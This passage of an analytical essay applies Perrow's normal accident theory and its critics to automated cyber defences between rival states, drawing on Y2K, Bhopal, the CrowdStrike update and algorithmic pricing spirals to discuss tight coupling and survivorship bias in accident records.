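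Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow wrongly concluded that accidents are inevitable because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices, which make a system more complicated. Amazon's extra copies and locks illustrate this problem. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. They can prepare for an accident without predicting its cause, as a ship carries lifeboats though no one knows why it might sink. Dulac and colleagues make the better case here, because a government can choose not to automate attacks on outside machines.

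Perrow later narrowed his theory. Many computers mishandled the date when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and he wrote that the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He concluded that the theory suits single systems, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. By that reasoning, it applies better to one state's automated defence than to those of two rival states. Of the futures Caton sketched, the one most prone to extreme events also involves a single system. In that future, called "Self Inflicted", a military's own uniform, separate network fails without any outside cause. Automatic counterattacks, however, would couple two states' defences tightly.

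### The accidents that never happened

All these comparisons start from accidents that became famous. Perrow points to a similar weakness in accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B at a plant after an accident blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had both and no accident. Several of the cases involved missing limits, but an unknown number of programs without limits have run for years without trouble. The argument for limits therefore has to rest on how they work. For example, a maximum price would have stopped the book-price spiral, however common such spirals are.

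A disaster usually needs several things to go wrong together. In 1984 a leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the other conditions at Bhopal had been present. Someone who knew only about Bhopal would overestimate how often such leaks kill thousands of people, though the 17 releases alone might make them seem harmless.

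A good record can also be misleading. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike had released four updates of the same type without trouble. Four successes are weak evidence of safety, since even if each update had a 50 percent chance of causing a crash, all four would go well one time in 16. None of these four used the 21st piece of information, so even four hundred like them would not have exposed the flaw. Two states' automated defences could similarly interact many times in peacetime without trouble, then react differently in a crisis, when both governments had given them wider authority.

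Whether outsiders hear of an accident also depends on who owns the systems. Amazon's prices are public, regulators investigated the flash crash, and AWS publishes accounts of its major failures. Johnson and colleagues could find 18,520 brief jumps in share prices because exchanges keep detailed records. Armed forces have good reasons to keep failures in their networks secret, so automated defences may have interacted harmfully without outsiders hearing of it.
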